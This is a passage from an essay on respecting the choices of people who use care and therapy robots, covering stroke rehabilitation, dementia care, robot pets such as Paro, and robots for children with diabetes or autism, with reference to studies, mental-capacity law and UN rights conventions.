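If she is tired, stopping may also be the better therapy. Feingold Polak and Levy-Tzedek, in *Insights from a Long-Term in-the-Wild Study with Post-Stroke Patients*, advise that a patient should rest or end the session once fatigue means she can't do the task without undesirable compensatory movements. For example, she might lean her whole body towards the shelf because her arm won't reach, and placing another ten jars would give her more practice at leaning. If she mentions chest pain, dizziness or new weakness, the robot should call a clinician immediately.

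She may be bored and prefer the card game to another shelf of jars. Or she may be tired of the feedback. One of Pepper's stock lines is "Try to do it faster next time", and some of the younger patients in the study did not want spoken comments after every round. The robot could offer to keep quiet and show a thumbs-up on its screen.

If she chooses to stop, the robot may mention that two more rounds would complete the level, but only if she has said beforehand that she likes that sort of push. Otherwise it should say goodbye as cheerfully as it would after a full session. The record can show that she trained for 18 minutes, but her reason for stopping should go to the therapist only if she agrees. The next session should start where this one stopped, with no extra rounds to make up for the missed ones.

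If she stops early four times in a row, her therapist should talk to her about it. The fourth level may be too hard, or the sessions may come straight after physiotherapy, when her arm is already tired. Or she may have asked her son to move the jars down to the worktop. She can then cook without reaching the shelf, and might prefer to spend her remaining sessions learning to chop onions.

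## What does respecting choice require when a person has dementia?

The woman who wants to cook again can tell her therapist why she stopped, but a person with dementia may be unable to explain a refusal, or may forget it an hour later. People with dementia rarely lose the ability to make every decision at once, so these difficulties alone don't mean that somebody else should make all their choices.

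A woman with dementia who lives in a care home might no longer be able to follow her bank statements but still know that she prefers tea to juice. She might also tell a reminder robot to go away when it interrupts her favourite programme.

### One decision at a time

Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, the home couldn't treat her confusion about money as proof that she can't decide about the robot. NICE, which publishes health and social care guidance, lists the Act's principles. Everyone is initially presumed to have capacity. Helpers must take all practicable steps to help a person decide before concluding that she can't, and an unwise decision doesn't by itself show that she lacks capacity. A guide from Gloucestershire Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust gives the example of someone who can't make a complex financial decision but can still decide what to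 buy at the local shop.

Robots mostly ask about small things. Answering a yes-or-no question about exercising now, like the one Robbie asks Brian Marquis, takes far less understanding than deciding whether to sell a house. And if the postwoman turns down her exercises and her hips stiffen, that doesn't show she lacked the capacity to refuse.

The duty to help a person decide affects how and when a robot should ask questions. Someone with dementia who can't answer "What would you like to drink?" may be able to choose between pictures of a teapot and a juice carton. She may also answer better after breakfast than at dusk. A robot that asks one quick question and records "no response" hasn't taken all practicable steps to help her.

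If she lacks capacity for a particular decision, the Act lets others make it in her best interests. A robot can report that she seemed confused, but a person has to assess her capacity.

### May anyone decide for another person?

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others. Legal capacity is the standing to hold rights and exercise them, for instance by signing a contract. In *General comment No. 1* (2014), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities argues that a lack of decision-making capacity must never be grounds for denying anyone legal capacity.

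On this reading, even the careful English test is discriminatory, because it lets others take over a person's decision. The committee objects that such tests are applied to disabled people in particular, and that they are based on the assumption that the inner workings of a mind can be measured.

The committee wants countries to replace substitute decisions, which one person makes for another, with supported ones. A supporter might explain the options, help the person communicate, or help her write down her wishes in advance. If nobody can work out what she wants after significant efforts, supporters should follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences" rather than their own view of her best interests. A later correction to the comment broadened the definition of substitute decision-making to cover any system with one of three features, such as relying on objective best interests.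 The first version seemed to require all three.

Somebody will still have to decide for a woman in late dementia who can't speak or point. Whoever interprets her wishes chooses her lunch, even if we call this support. But the committee's approach can still change which lunch she gets. Suppose the postwoman keeps refusing the water that a robot offers. A helper thinking of her best interests might have the robot offer it more often, while one thinking of her preferences might remember that she has never liked plain water and bring tea.

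The approaches are harder to reconcile when a present wish is dangerous, for example when someone wants to walk along a main road in her slippers. The committee defends the right to take risks and make mistakes, but it also wants support systems to protect life and physical safety. The committee seems right about which question helpers should ask, but too confident that asking it removes the need for anyone to decide.

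Governments have been slow to follow. In its 2025 review of Finland, the committee was still concerned about the large numbers of disabled people under guardianship (compiled in International Disability Alliance, 2025).

A robot's designers don't have to settle this dispute. On either view, the robot should help the postwoman make her wishes known, and should fetch a person when those wishes are unclear and something serious depends on them.

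### How much support could a robot give?

In *Relational Autonomy, Dementia, and AI-Based Care Robots*, Kropf (2025) takes a relational view of autonomy, in which people who know a person with dementia can ensure that her values still inform decisions after she can no longer state them. If autonomy means reasoning and acting alone, she has less of it every year. Kropf gives the people who know her three tasks: finding out what she wants, acting to preserve it, and giving reasons for what they decide.

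A robot could do some of the work of identifying a person's wishes and helping to carry them out. If the postwoman says she needs the toilet, a robot that alerts a nurse has identified her wish, and one that goes with her has helped her carry it out. It could also phone her sister. People with dementia can reach a stage, as one caregiver quoted by Kropf put it, "where they ask the same question 100 times". A tired aide may start to avoid someone who does this, so a robot's main advantage may be that it will keep answering.

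Kropf limits the argument to early dementia because people in later stages need more help than these robots can give. The robots can't hold a person's hand on the way to the toilet or steady someone who stumbles. They also can't offer human closeness, though Kropf thinks some people may feel less alone with a robot.

The third job is the hardest. A robot can tell a nurse that it took the postwoman down the hallway because she wanted to go. Kropf suggests this might loosely count as a justification, even though the robot is only reporting what its program did. But a nurse who took her for a walk would have to defend the decision to the family, and might lose her job if it had been reckless. A robot faces no such consequences, so somebody else has to answer for what it does.

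Kropf also thinks that the novelty of robots helps. Hardly anyone has long experience of them, so people with dementia start at no disadvantage and have no bad childhood memories of robots. But someone who can't remember meeting the robot yesterday may find it alarming every morning, and Kropf accepts that a frightening robot would make people overcome the same fear repeatedly.

The account is least convincing about intervention. To stop a person from falling out of a chair, a robot might act against her wishes. Kropf replies that people would accuse a nurse of neglect for failing to react, and that stepping in can even strengthen relational autonomy. Perhaps the nurse should step in, but it doesn't follow that the woman becomes more autonomous. If protecting her against her wishes counted as making her more autonomous, the concept could no longer limit paternalism, which was Khader's complaint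 about the stronger relational theories. It would be more honest to say that the robot limited her freedom to keep her safe, and then ask whether that was necessary.

### The postwoman and the robot cat

For most of her life, the postwoman couldn't stand gadgets. Then a member of staff put a robot cat on her lap, and now she strokes it for an hour every afternoon, smiling. Her son is upset and says she would have hated this.

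The son has a case, because he has known his mother for fifty years and dementia shouldn't cancel everything she stood for. Kropf, too, wants relatives to draw on the person's earlier self when they decide. But his mother no longer holds the opinion he is defending, and she is the one who will have a dull afternoon without the cat.

How much her earlier view should count depends on what it was.

| What she said years ago | What it tells the home now |
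|---|---|
| "I can't stand gadgets." | Not much, since tastes also change without dementia |
| "Don't let anyone make a fool of me." | Staff should avoid baby talk and shouldn't put her photograph with the cat in the newsletter |
| "If I get dementia, no robot animals, even if I seem to like them." | Staff should not introduce one |

Only the last statement anticipates her present situation. The UN committee says people should be able to make such plans and decide for themselves when they take effect. But it describes the plans as guidance for times when people may be unable to communicate their wishes, and the postwoman is communicating hers by reaching for the cat.

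If she already has the robot cat when her son finds the document, taking the robot away at once would hurt her, and she wouldn't be able to understand why. The home could arrange visits from a real cat and let the robot drop out of use if she likes the visits as much. If she keeps asking for the robot, she should have it.

The reverse case is easier. Suppose a man who loved gadgets asked in advance for a robot companion, and now shouts whenever it comes in. His earlier enthusiasm was a good reason to offer him a robot, but doesn't oblige him to put up with one.

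### Yes and no without words

When the postwoman reaches for the cat, she is giving assent, though she couldn't sign a consent form for it. A robot might detect some of the same signs that a carer would, but most of these signs are ambiguous.

| What the robot might detect | What it could mean | A cautious response |
|---|---|---|
| She strokes it or reaches for it | She likes it, or feels she has to look after it | Stay, and keep checking |
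| She turns her head away | She wants it to stop, or the sun is in her eyes | Pause, then ask once |
| She sits still and says nothing | She is content, sleepy or past objecting | Don't count it as a yes |
| She pushes it away, cries or shouts | She is refusing, frightened or in pain | Back off and fetch a person |

Robots cannot yet reliably interpret the non-verbal signs of people with dementia. Kropf says that Nao and Pepper can attend to gestures and facial expressions, but that such signs still pose major challenges for them, and that human carers already struggle to read people with dementia. Better cameras and software would only partly solve the problem, because a program can recognise a smile correctly without determining whether the person is smiling at the robot or out of politeness.

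Some mistakes also matter more than others. If a robot cat leaves when the postwoman wants it to stay, she misses a pleasant half-hour, but if it stays when she wants it to leave, it sits on the lap of someone who is afraid of it. It should therefore need less evidence to leave than to stay. This rule works less well for drinks, because a robot that simply gave up the first time she turned her head away from tea could leave her thirsty. It should stop offering the tea but also tell an aide.

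People can also check whether someone with dementia is willing to use a robot. In *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement*, Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026) describe doing this with Paro, a robot baby seal that moves and makes noises when people stroke it or talk to it. Relatives or guardians signed the consent forms for residents of Japanese group homes for people with dementia, and staff asked the residents themselves whenever they could. Staff also watched how each resident reacted to the seal, left out anyone who showed an aversion to it, and checked again on the day whether residents were willing.

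That procedure is better than relying on a relative's signature, but it still had a gap. Staff put Paro on the central table of the day room and announced, "Please play with PARO," so a resident who was merely tired of the seal had to leave the room or sit through the hour.

### Is it wrong to comfort someone with a false animal?

The postwoman has named the robot cat and sometimes asks whether anyone has fed it. If she thinks it is alive, part of her comfort rests on the false belief that a creature is pleased to see her. Most people would not want affection of that kind for themselves, however pleasant it felt. Some ethicists argue that designers who closely copy living pets deliberately deceive people and disregard their dignity.

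One reply to the charge of deception is that motives and consequences matter more than the false belief, so a carer who gives a woman a robot cat to calm her is not a swindler. Another is that she may have no false belief, or not a steady one. Adults cry at films without thinking that anyone has died, and a woman who asks about cat food at three o'clock may say "it's only a toy" at four. If the alternative is a sedative, it may also be worse than the deception. *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots* (Leineweber, Keusgen et al., 2026), a review of 248 publications, found no settled view in the literature on whether health gains make such deception acceptable.

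These replies justify leaving a mistaken belief alone to comfort someone, but not using it to control them. Staff needn't correct the postwoman every time she talks to the cat, but they shouldn't tell her it will go hungry unless she takes her tablets, because that would be using her mistake to get their way. The UN committee counts deception and manipulation as signs of undue influence over people who rely on support. If she sincerely asks whether the cat is alive, she should get a kind and truthful answer.

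A robot that talks will face such questions more often. *How AI and robots provide companionship for people with Alzheimer's* (Euronews, September 2026) reported that French hospitals and care homes were testing conversational robots. A widow might ask one when her husband is coming home. It shouldn't invent a time. It could ask her to talk about him, and call someone if she is distressed.

#### Does Paro help?

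The case for tolerating a false belief about a robot animal is weaker if the robot does little good. Researchers have studied Paro more than most robots, but many of the trials are small. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, a meta-analysis, includes the two 2013 trials below.

| Trial | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2013 | 9 people with Paro, 9 with a reading activity | Better quality of life and more pleasure with Paro |
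| New Zealand, 2013 | 17 people with Paro, 17 with crafts, films or bingo | No main effect on quality of life; slightly less depression and loneliness |
| Japan, published 2026 | 32 people with three Paro sessions a week, 53 with one | Less burden on carers; no clear difference in symptoms |

In the Japanese trial, by Inoue and colleagues, the burden score (0 to 60) had improved after a month by 3.29 points more in the group with three sessions (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 6.26). The score for symptoms such as agitation and anxiety, which has a maximum of 36, improved by 1.98 points more in that group, but the interval ran from 4.10 points more improvement to 0.15 points less, so chance could explain the difference.

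The researchers wanted 147 participants but stopped early because of COVID-19. They assigned whole facilities to the two schedules, and the groups differed from the start, with average symptom scores of 8.5 and 5.4. Every group had Paro, so the trial can't show what would have happened without it. The care workers who supplied the scores could see how often the seal came. Takanori Shibata, who developed Paro, co-wrote the paper.

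The clearest gain was therefore for the staff. That is worth having, but it is not evidence that the residents wanted the seal.

Reviews report more favourable results. *Increasing efficiency and well-being?* counts seven Paro studies with significant effects on well-being, including three on quality of life, where the benefit seemed to take seven to ten weeks to develop. This count doesn't show how many other studies tested for an effect and found none. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* describes a study in which people with milder impairment and less agitation benefited more. In another study, people with severe dementia kept a stable quality of life and used less psychotropic medication.

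These results don't show whether the benefit depends on believing that the seal is alive. Inoue and colleagues cite a study in which Paro was associated with more engagement and less agitation whether it was switched on or off. This suggests its movements and noises may matter less than its makers hoped. But Paro still looks like a seal when it is off, and a resident may think it is asleep.

#### What care staff notice

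*The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings* (Koh, Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues, 2023) analysed interviews with 12 care professionals and 10 managers from eight Irish nursing homes. All 22 thought a robot pet should suit the resident's life history, including whether the person liked animals and which ones. A home should not give a robot dog to a man who was once bitten by a dog just because one is available.

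Some staff also thought that residents would accept the pets only if they looked real, although this realism is the feature that troubles philosophers most. One staff member called the appearance "extremely important, especially for somebody with dementia".

They were less troubled by attachment than an outsider might expect. At one home, a resident had become so possessive of a robot pet that she wouldn't let anyone else hold it, though other residents thought it was real and wanted a turn. The home tried to get more pets. This was practical, and more affordable with the simple Joy for All animals, which cost about 110 to 130 euros each, than with Paro, at about 6,000. But buying a second cat wouldn't help another resident, whose attachment had disrupted her daily routine.

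Only seven of the 22 participants had used a robot pet with residents, and the rest were judging partly from a five-minute video. In a companion paper, *Determinants of implementing of pet robots in nursing homes for dementia care*, some staff wanted to reassess residents over time, in case changes in their capacity made a pet distressing, but others pointed out that homes were short of people to do the reassessments.

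Residents' own views are harder to find. *Designing socially assistive robots* (2025) draws on 17 interviews about robots for people with dementia, but only one interviewee had dementia. People in the early stages can often say what they think of a robot cat, so researchers should interview more of them.

### Which worries have evidence behind them?

In the publications they reviewed, Leineweber and colleagues found recurring worries about deception, loss of privacy, isolation, growing dependence on machines, and designs that make older people seem childish. Most of these worries come with a hope that robots will have the opposite effect. A robot might replace a resident's visitors, or it might be company for someone who has none. It might also weaken a resident's skills, although it could spare her from asking an aide for every small thing.

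A worry that appears often in the literature is not necessarily well founded, since Leineweber and colleagues did not grade the quality of the publications. They warn that much of the debate is speculative hope and fear. Claims about quality of life, in particular, still lack enough evidence. Leineweber and colleagues also doubt the popular claim that social robots will give carers more time to talk to residents, because social robots are meant to take on some of that contact. Many of the examples in the literature are jobs like carrying things or disinfecting door handles, which a machine without social abilities could do.

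Some writers have the even more speculative fear that people who leave care to robots will get less practice at compassion. That could happen, but it would take years to find out. Staff have at least seen the attachment that Koh's interviewees described.

The review does not settle who should decide when a person is cognitively impaired, or whether a robot may ever act without consent to protect someone. Both questions arise when a resident with dementia repeatedly tries to leave. The review also largely misses robots that use current language models, because its search ended in March 2023.

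### When someone keeps walking out

A retired baker in the same home gets up at four in the morning and heads for the front door because he thinks he is due at work. The home could lock the door, fit a sensor that alerts the night staff, give him a tracking tag, or have a robot follow him.

Until June 2026, UK law used a fairly simple test to decide whether such measures deprived a person of liberty and so required legal safeguards. The test focused on continuous supervision and lack of freedom to leave, according to the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* (2026). The Supreme Court replaced it with a judgment about the person's whole situation, including the type, duration and effects of the restrictions. The change took effect immediately across the UK, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to the definition of deprivation of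 liberty* (2026).

When it overruled Cheshire West, the Supreme Court said that a person without legal capacity may still have a basic understanding of where he lives and show that he accepts it, and that his opinion should then count. It also said that nobody should infer consent where there is serious doubt (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West*). Three charities that took part in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation" (Local Government Lawyer, *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*).

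The court gives weight to what people with dementia express, which the old test largely ignored, and a man who is happy in his home may not need a legal process to confirm it. But quiet acceptance can also come from habit, sedation or having given up, and fewer people may now get an independent check. Robots increase that risk because they make constant supervision cheap and easy to overlook. The court itself listed electronic monitoring among the measures that carers can overuse or abuse.

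The baker is trying to leave at four in the morning, so he is not quietly accepting his situation. Even when a court finds no deprivation of liberty, the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights still matters. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Article 8 protections after AGNI* (2026) discusses an October judgment about twin sisters in which the court considered what this right requires in such cases.

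The home can judge a tracking tag by what it lets him do. If staff use it so that he can walk round the garden alone or go to the corner shop, it gives him freedom that a locked door would not, but if they use it only to fetch him back sooner, it works much like the lock. Staff should also try to find out why he walks, because he needs different help if he is looking for a toilet than if he is looking for his bakery.

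At four o'clock, the robot shouldn't block his way or tell him the bakery has closed for the day. It can ask where he is going, mention the time, and call the night aide before he reaches the road. She may have to stop him from going out alone in the dark, and if she does, she should record it. She could also walk with him for a while, or take him to the kitchen and let him make some dough.

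## How should a robot treat a child's choices?

The care home could ask the retired baker's family what he had cared about all his life. A seven-year-old has a much shorter history, and many of her preferences will change before she grows up. She also can't give legally valid consent to most medical care, so her parents usually decide for her. A robot should still respect the choices she can make now and help her learn to make harder ones.

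Suppose a girl has type 1 diabetes and needs insulin every day to stay alive. She can't refuse it the way an adult with heart failure can refuse a water tablet. But within about ten years she will have to manage her diabetes herself, and she will be badly prepared if nobody has ever let her decide anything about it.

### Parents consent, but the child has a say

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives every child who can form a view the right to express it on all matters that affect her. Adults must give that view due weight according to her age and maturity. The article does not give her a veto, but her opinion should count for more as she grows up.

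Children don't have to put their views into words. In its 2009 comment on the right to be heard, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child included play, body language, facial expressions and drawing among the ways children express themselves. A toddler who hides behind her father when a robot rolls in has expressed a view, and the robot should back away.

How much weight a robot should give a child's refusal also depends on what she is refusing. The ages below are rough guides, because some 11-year-olds are ready for decisions that some 14-year-olds are not.

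| Decision | At seven | At fourteen |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to have insulin | Her parents and doctors decide | They still decide, but owe her a serious answer if she objects |
| How much insulin to take with lunch | A parent works it out and lets her guess first | She works it out and a parent checks |
| Which finger to prick for a blood test | She decides | She decides |
| Whether to play a diabetes game with a robot | She decides | She decides |

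A robot should offer a child a choice only if it will accept her answer. "Would you like your injection now?" is a bad question if she has to have the injection. "It's time for your injection. Which leg?" is more honest. But small choices can become a way to keep her quiet about bigger ones. If she tells the robot that she hates injections at school because people stare, the robot should offer to help her tell her parents.

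Parents may overrule a child with diabetes more often than anyone may overrule a competent adult. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, meaning that adults should not close off important options before a child is old enough to choose among them. That is a good reason to insist that she take her insulin, but also a reason not to let a robot manage her diabetes so smoothly that she never learns to do it herself.

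If Liedo is right that a robot can't have the kind of relationship that permits paternalism, it doesn't gain the parents' authority by being in their home. The robot can remind a child of her mother's rule about sweets, but it shouldn't make up its own rules.

### A quiz about diabetes

Blanson Henkemans, Bierman and colleagues (2017), in *Design and evaluation of a personal robot playing a self-management education game*, tried to build some of this into a quiz. They recruited 27 children with type 1 diabetes, aged 7 to 14, through a Dutch hospital. Parents gave written consent, and the children agreed aloud and initialled their own form. Sixteen played the quiz with a Nao robot called Charlie in three sessions, six weeks apart, and the other 11 had their usual care.

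The child and the robot took turns asking each other multiple-choice questions from a tablet mounted on a seesaw. Some were about diabetes, such as what to do before playing sport, and others were about unrelated topics, such as which side of the road people drive on in Thailand. The robot got about one question in five wrong, so the child had a fair chance of winning.

About half of the children who played did so with a neutral robot, and the rest with a "personal" one based on self-determination theory. To support autonomy, the personal robot set questions in situations from the child's own life, such as needing to urinate often during a game of football. It also commented on the child's mood and asked whether they wanted to continue. To support competence and relatedness, it praised progress, encouraged competition, used the child's name and lit its eyes in the child's favourite colour.

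After each session, the children rated nine statements about the robot from 1 to 7, including "When I am with the robot, I feel free to be who I am". The researchers averaged the ratings for autonomy, competence and relatedness into one score.

| Session | Personal robot | Neutral robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.94 | 5.16 |
| 2 | 5.50 | 4.91 |
| 3 | 5.51 | 4.40 |

The difference in the third session was statistically significant (P = 0.02), but of the three needs, only competence differed significantly by itself. Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues (2026) report in *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction*, a review of 22 studies, that the personal robot significantly increased autonomy, which goes further than the original results. Scores also fell in both groups after the first session, so the personal robot mostly kept good ratings that the neutral one lost.

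The personal robot differed in many ways, so the trial can't show which of them mattered. The children may have liked hearing that they were getting better at the quiz. Choice is a particularly doubtful explanation. Children with the neutral robot could apparently stop early too, since Blanson Henkemans and colleagues counted how many rounds the children in both groups decided to play. In another study that Glawe and colleagues reviewed, offering choice alone had no discernible effect on how people saw a robot that kept them company while they learned. The diabetes trial also had only seven to nine children in each group.

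The personal robot was more popular. All the children who played with it said they would play a fourth time, compared with only four of those who played with the neutral robot. One child gave a good reason for stopping: "It is fun, but three times is enough."

Both robots seem to have taught the children about diabetes. After three sessions, the two robot groups answered about 27 and 26 of 30 questions correctly, compared with 23 in the group that had usual care. The difference between the robots was small enough that it could be due to chance. A considerate manner may therefore be worth having because children enjoy it, even if it doesn't help them learn more.

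Repeatedly asking children to choose can also annoy them. From the third round onwards, the robot asked after every round whether the child wanted to go on. In the videos, children sighed, yawned and rolled their eyes when it kept asking, repeated quiz questions or talked over them. In one scripted line, the personal robot said that the child seemed bored, then asked if they would like another round anyway. A bored child might say yes out of politeness, especially with a parent and a researcher in the room. It would be better to show children at the start how to stop the game, remind them once, and then let them play.

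Managing diabetes also takes more than knowing the answers. *Socio-Cognitive Engineering of a Robotic Partner for Child's Diabetes Self-Management* describes a later project to pass responsibility gradually to the child. Under the plan, children would get personal learning goals, the reasons for those goals, and tasks matched in difficulty to their skill. For the seven-year-old, this could mean guessing how much sugar is in her lunch before her father tells her. A few years later, she might work out the dose and have him check it.

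### Exercise for teenagers and patients on the ward

Teenagers are closer to making their own medical decisions, and they may be quicker to resent a robot that tells them what to do. In *Comparing backstories of a Socially Assistive Robot exercise buddy for adolescent youth*, Swift-Spong, Wen and colleagues (2016) studied a robot that kept young people company while they exercised. Glawe and colleagues report that the participants were overweight adolescents whose average autonomy score was higher after the programme than before it.

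The increase is weak evidence that the robot helped. Glawe and colleagues call it only descriptive, meaning that the average went up but the result shows nothing beyond that. There was also no group that exercised without a robot, so the teenagers might have felt freer because they had got used to the exercises or the researchers.

We also can't tell from the score whose idea it was to exercise. A 15-year-old boy might welcome a robot that suggests drills if he wants to get fit for basketball, but if his parents signed him up because they worry about his weight, he might hear the same suggestion as another comment on his body. The robot should ask him what he wants to get better at, and it shouldn't mention weight unless he does.

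Designers should be more careful about giving robots invented feelings with young children than with teenagers. If a robot said that it used to hate exercise too, a teenager would probably know that this was made up, and might enjoy it as he would a character in a game. A six-year-old might believe it and feel that she was letting a friend down by resting.

Designing robots for children in rehabilitation is harder, because the exercises can be tiring, uncomfortable and repetitive. *Adapting a General Purpose Social Robot for Paediatric Rehabilitation through In-situ Design* (2017) describes the challenge as "maintaining compliance and focus". Its Nao robot led children, most of whom had cerebral palsy, through prescribed exercises for up to 30 minutes without an engineer's help. The plan was for children to exercise with it on the ward when no therapist was there, and later at home.

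An adult, such as the woman who wanted to cook again, can decide that the exercises aren't worth it, but a six-year-old can't yet weigh half an hour of boredom against how well she will walk at twenty. Her parents and therapist may therefore reasonably insist on more exercise than she would choose. She can still pick the order, the music and when to rest. If she refuses to go on, the robot should pause and fetch an adult rather than insist. The adult can see whether she is bored or in pain, and can end the session for the day.

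### Has a calm child agreed?

Hospitals could also use robots to help children through needles and other frightening procedures. Suppose researchers randomly assigned children to get a flu shot from a nurse alone or from a nurse accompanied by a Nao robot that danced to distract them. Suppose the children, their parents and the nurses all rated distress lower when the robot was there.

That would be a worthwhile result, since a fear of needles can last for years. But the nurses and parents would see the robot, which might influence their ratings. The trial would also measure only how upset the children were, and a child can be calm for several reasons.

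A child who shows little distress during a needle procedure may have understood what the needle was for and decided to put up with it. She may also have been watching the robot dance and barely noticed the nurse, or she may have stopped objecting because she realized nobody was going to listen. She could get the same low distress score in all three cases, but she has agreed to the procedure only in the first.

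Distraction works by drawing a child's attention away from the procedure, so it can also draw her attention away from the chance to object. If her parents have consented to a vaccination she needs, distracting her is still kinder than letting her cry. But staff shouldn't record her calmness as assent, and they shouldn't use a robot to get a child through an optional procedure that she would have refused if she had been paying attention.

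A child can have more say while she is being prepared for a procedure. A robot could show her the equipment beforehand, answer her questions and let her give a doll an injection. She could then choose whether to sit on her mother's lap, whether to watch, and whether to have the robot distract her, since some children prefer to see what is happening.

The robot also has to be truthful. If it tells her that the needle won't hurt, she will find out within a minute that it was wrong. If it starts a funny dance to distract her from the nurse, she may be frightened the next time it dances. Truthfulness matters most for children like the girl with diabetes, who will have needles all their lives and need to trust the people and machines around them.

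The child could also have a signal that makes everyone pause, such as raising her hand. The nurse should explain when the signal will work, because nobody can stop halfway through pushing in a needle. If she keeps using it and never feels ready, her parents may have to decide that the nurse should go ahead. They should then tell her so, instead of having the robot pretend that the choice is still hers.

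### Giving autistic children fewer hints

Much of the research on robots for children concerns autism. One approach is graded cueing, a form of graded assistance that relies on hints. In *A Computational Model of Graded Cueing*, Greczek, Atrash and Matarić (2013) adapted it for a game in which a child copies a robot's arm poses.

The robot has four prompts, ordered from vague to specific. It uses a probabilistic model of how well the child has done so far to choose the first one. If the child still gets the pose wrong, the robot gives the next prompt. If the most specific prompt fails, the robot tries a different pose so the child doesn't get stuck on one that is too hard.

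Greczek and Matarić's *Toward Encouraging User Autonomy in Socially Assistive Human-Robot Interaction* reports a test with 12 autistic children aged 7 to 10. Six got graded prompts, and the other six always got the most specific prompt. Each child had five 10-minute sessions over two and a half weeks, while a motion-tracking camera measured how closely their arms matched the robot's.

Children given graded prompts stayed the same or got slightly better at copying the poses, while the others stayed the same or got slightly worse. With so few children, neither change was statistically significant. The researchers also counted two incidents of frustration with graded prompts and four without. Greczek, Kaszubski and colleagues (2014) acknowledge in their original account, *Graded cueing feedback in robot-mediated imitation practice*, that the experiment didn't use the graded cueing model to its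 full extent. The test is therefore mild evidence that a robot can hold back help without making children do worse.

Greczek and Matarić say the method encourages autonomy, by which they mean that children do more of the task by themselves. This is executional autonomy at most, because the children didn't choose to practise arm poses and the prompts didn't help them decide whether the game was worth playing. An easy improvement would be to let the child lead half the rounds and have the robot copy.

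A later experiment gave children more to decide. They chose foods for a small robot dragon and put them on a plate, while the robot gave hints about which foods were healthy. Some children cleared the whole plate and started again, although the researchers had assumed that a child would change one food at a time. The researchers then changed the program so that it could follow this. They were right to adapt the robot to the children, because a less flexible robot might have treated a sensible new plan as a mistake.

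### Do these robots train children to obey?

Many autistic people object to both what therapies teach and how they teach it. They mainly criticise applied behaviour analysis, a widely used approach that breaks skills into small steps and rewards the responses the therapist wants. Some adults who went through it as children say it taught them to obey, put up with discomfort and hide how they felt. A child who has learned to do whatever an adult asks may also find it harder to refuse someone who wants to hurt them.

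A robot could make this worse because it can repeat an instruction indefinitely and reward a child hundreds of times for looking at its face, without detecting whether she minds. Critics could point to the copying game as an obvious example, since the child succeeds by doing exactly what the robot does.

*Co-Designing Social Robots for Social-Cognition Training with Autistic Adults* (Zohar, Benhamou and Laban, 2026) connects a related criticism to the double empathy problem. The researcher Damian Milton, who coined the term, argues that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, so the difficulty doesn't lie only in the autistic person. If he is right, lessons based entirely on how non-autistic people behave may teach autistic people to mask, which means suppressing or imitating behaviour to pass as non-autistic. Masking takes effort and can be emotionally harmful.

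Therapists who use behavioural methods reply that their field has changed. Many now teach through play, follow the child's interests and stop when she pulls away. They also point out that some of the skills they teach give children more control. A boy who hits people when a room gets too loud is better off if he can hold up a card to ask for a break. Complying with some instructions can also save a child's life, such as when a parent shouts to stop at the kerb.

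Researchers who build the robots say that many autistic children find them easier to deal with than people because robots are more predictable. The review *Artificial Empathy in Therapy and Healthcare* describes an experiment in which Marino and colleagues randomly assigned 14 children to group therapy with or without a robot assistant. The children's ability to recognise and understand emotions improved significantly with the robot.

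The suggestion that robots can help teach a skill doesn't answer critics who ask who decided that the child needed it. The evidence on the skills is also limited. Zohar and colleagues note that most studies of robots and autism test whether people can recognise posed expressions, and that the gains often don't carry over to ordinary life once the robot has gone.

Teaching a child in small steps need not make her obedient, as the therapists say. A robot could use the same four prompts to teach her to look people in the eye or to say "I don't like that". But the critics are right that the goal matters more than the method, and that adults often choose goals that make a child less noticeable instead of happier. Parents and therapists should be able to explain how a skill will help the child herself. If she flaps her hands when she is excited and it harms nobody, there is no reason for a robot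 to train her out of it.

A robot that teaches a girl to say "stop" should also accept her refusals during the lesson. If it carries on when she says "stop", it teaches her that the word doesn't work.

Autistic adults can help spot such problems, although they don't all oppose these robots. Zohar and colleagues cite research by Frenkel and others on robot-assisted social training for autistic children. Autistic adults raised more concerns about the training than other groups did, but their overall acceptance of it did not differ significantly.

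### A robot that people can outgrow

Zohar and colleagues asked five autistic men, aged 18 to 52, what sort of robot they would want for practising social situations. The men met online for one 90-minute session, where they talked and put notes on a shared digital whiteboard. One man needed more support and took part by writing, with his parent's help. One member of the research team was also autistic.

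The men worried that a robot might replace people or make its users lazy. One compared the robot to training wheels on a bicycle, which help a child at first but are no use if they never come off. Another said, "The robot should teach us to live without it."

They didn't want the robot to be too agreeable either. One complained that current AI always agrees and apologises, which leaves people expecting more success with others than they will have. They wanted a robot that would hold its ground so they could practise arguing and standing up for themselves without hurting anyone, which is almost the opposite of training people to comply.

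The men also wanted to set the purpose of each session. If someone told the robot that he wanted an interviewer to see him as reliable, it would judge his performance by that aim instead of a general standard of normal behaviour. They disagreed about whether feedback should come as a score, so Zohar and colleagues recommend letting each person choose. They agreed that the robot should stay out of private moments, such as a date, and one suggested leaving it behind in "any situation where you wouldn't take your mother".

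The five participants were all men who had come through one community network. They were speaking as adults about their own training, and were imagining a robot rather than reacting to one they had used. They can't tell us what a six-year-old autistic girl would like, and she might want a robot friend that never argues. Their views are better evidence of what she may later wish adults had thought about.

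Learning to manage without a robot is also the wrong goal for some people. Many adults with diabetes use alarms all their lives, and people don't generally consider them less autonomous for it. A boy who will always need help to speak should not lose a device that speaks for him because a designer wants him to be independent. A robot should gradually withdraw help that a child is outgrowing and keep providing help that lets the child do more. Moxie's help, by contrast, ended overnight when its maker closed.

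Greczek and Matarić had a similar aim for children. They assumed that a robot would have only limited time with each child, and wanted the child's independence to last after the robot left. To find out whether it does, someone has to observe the child without the robot.

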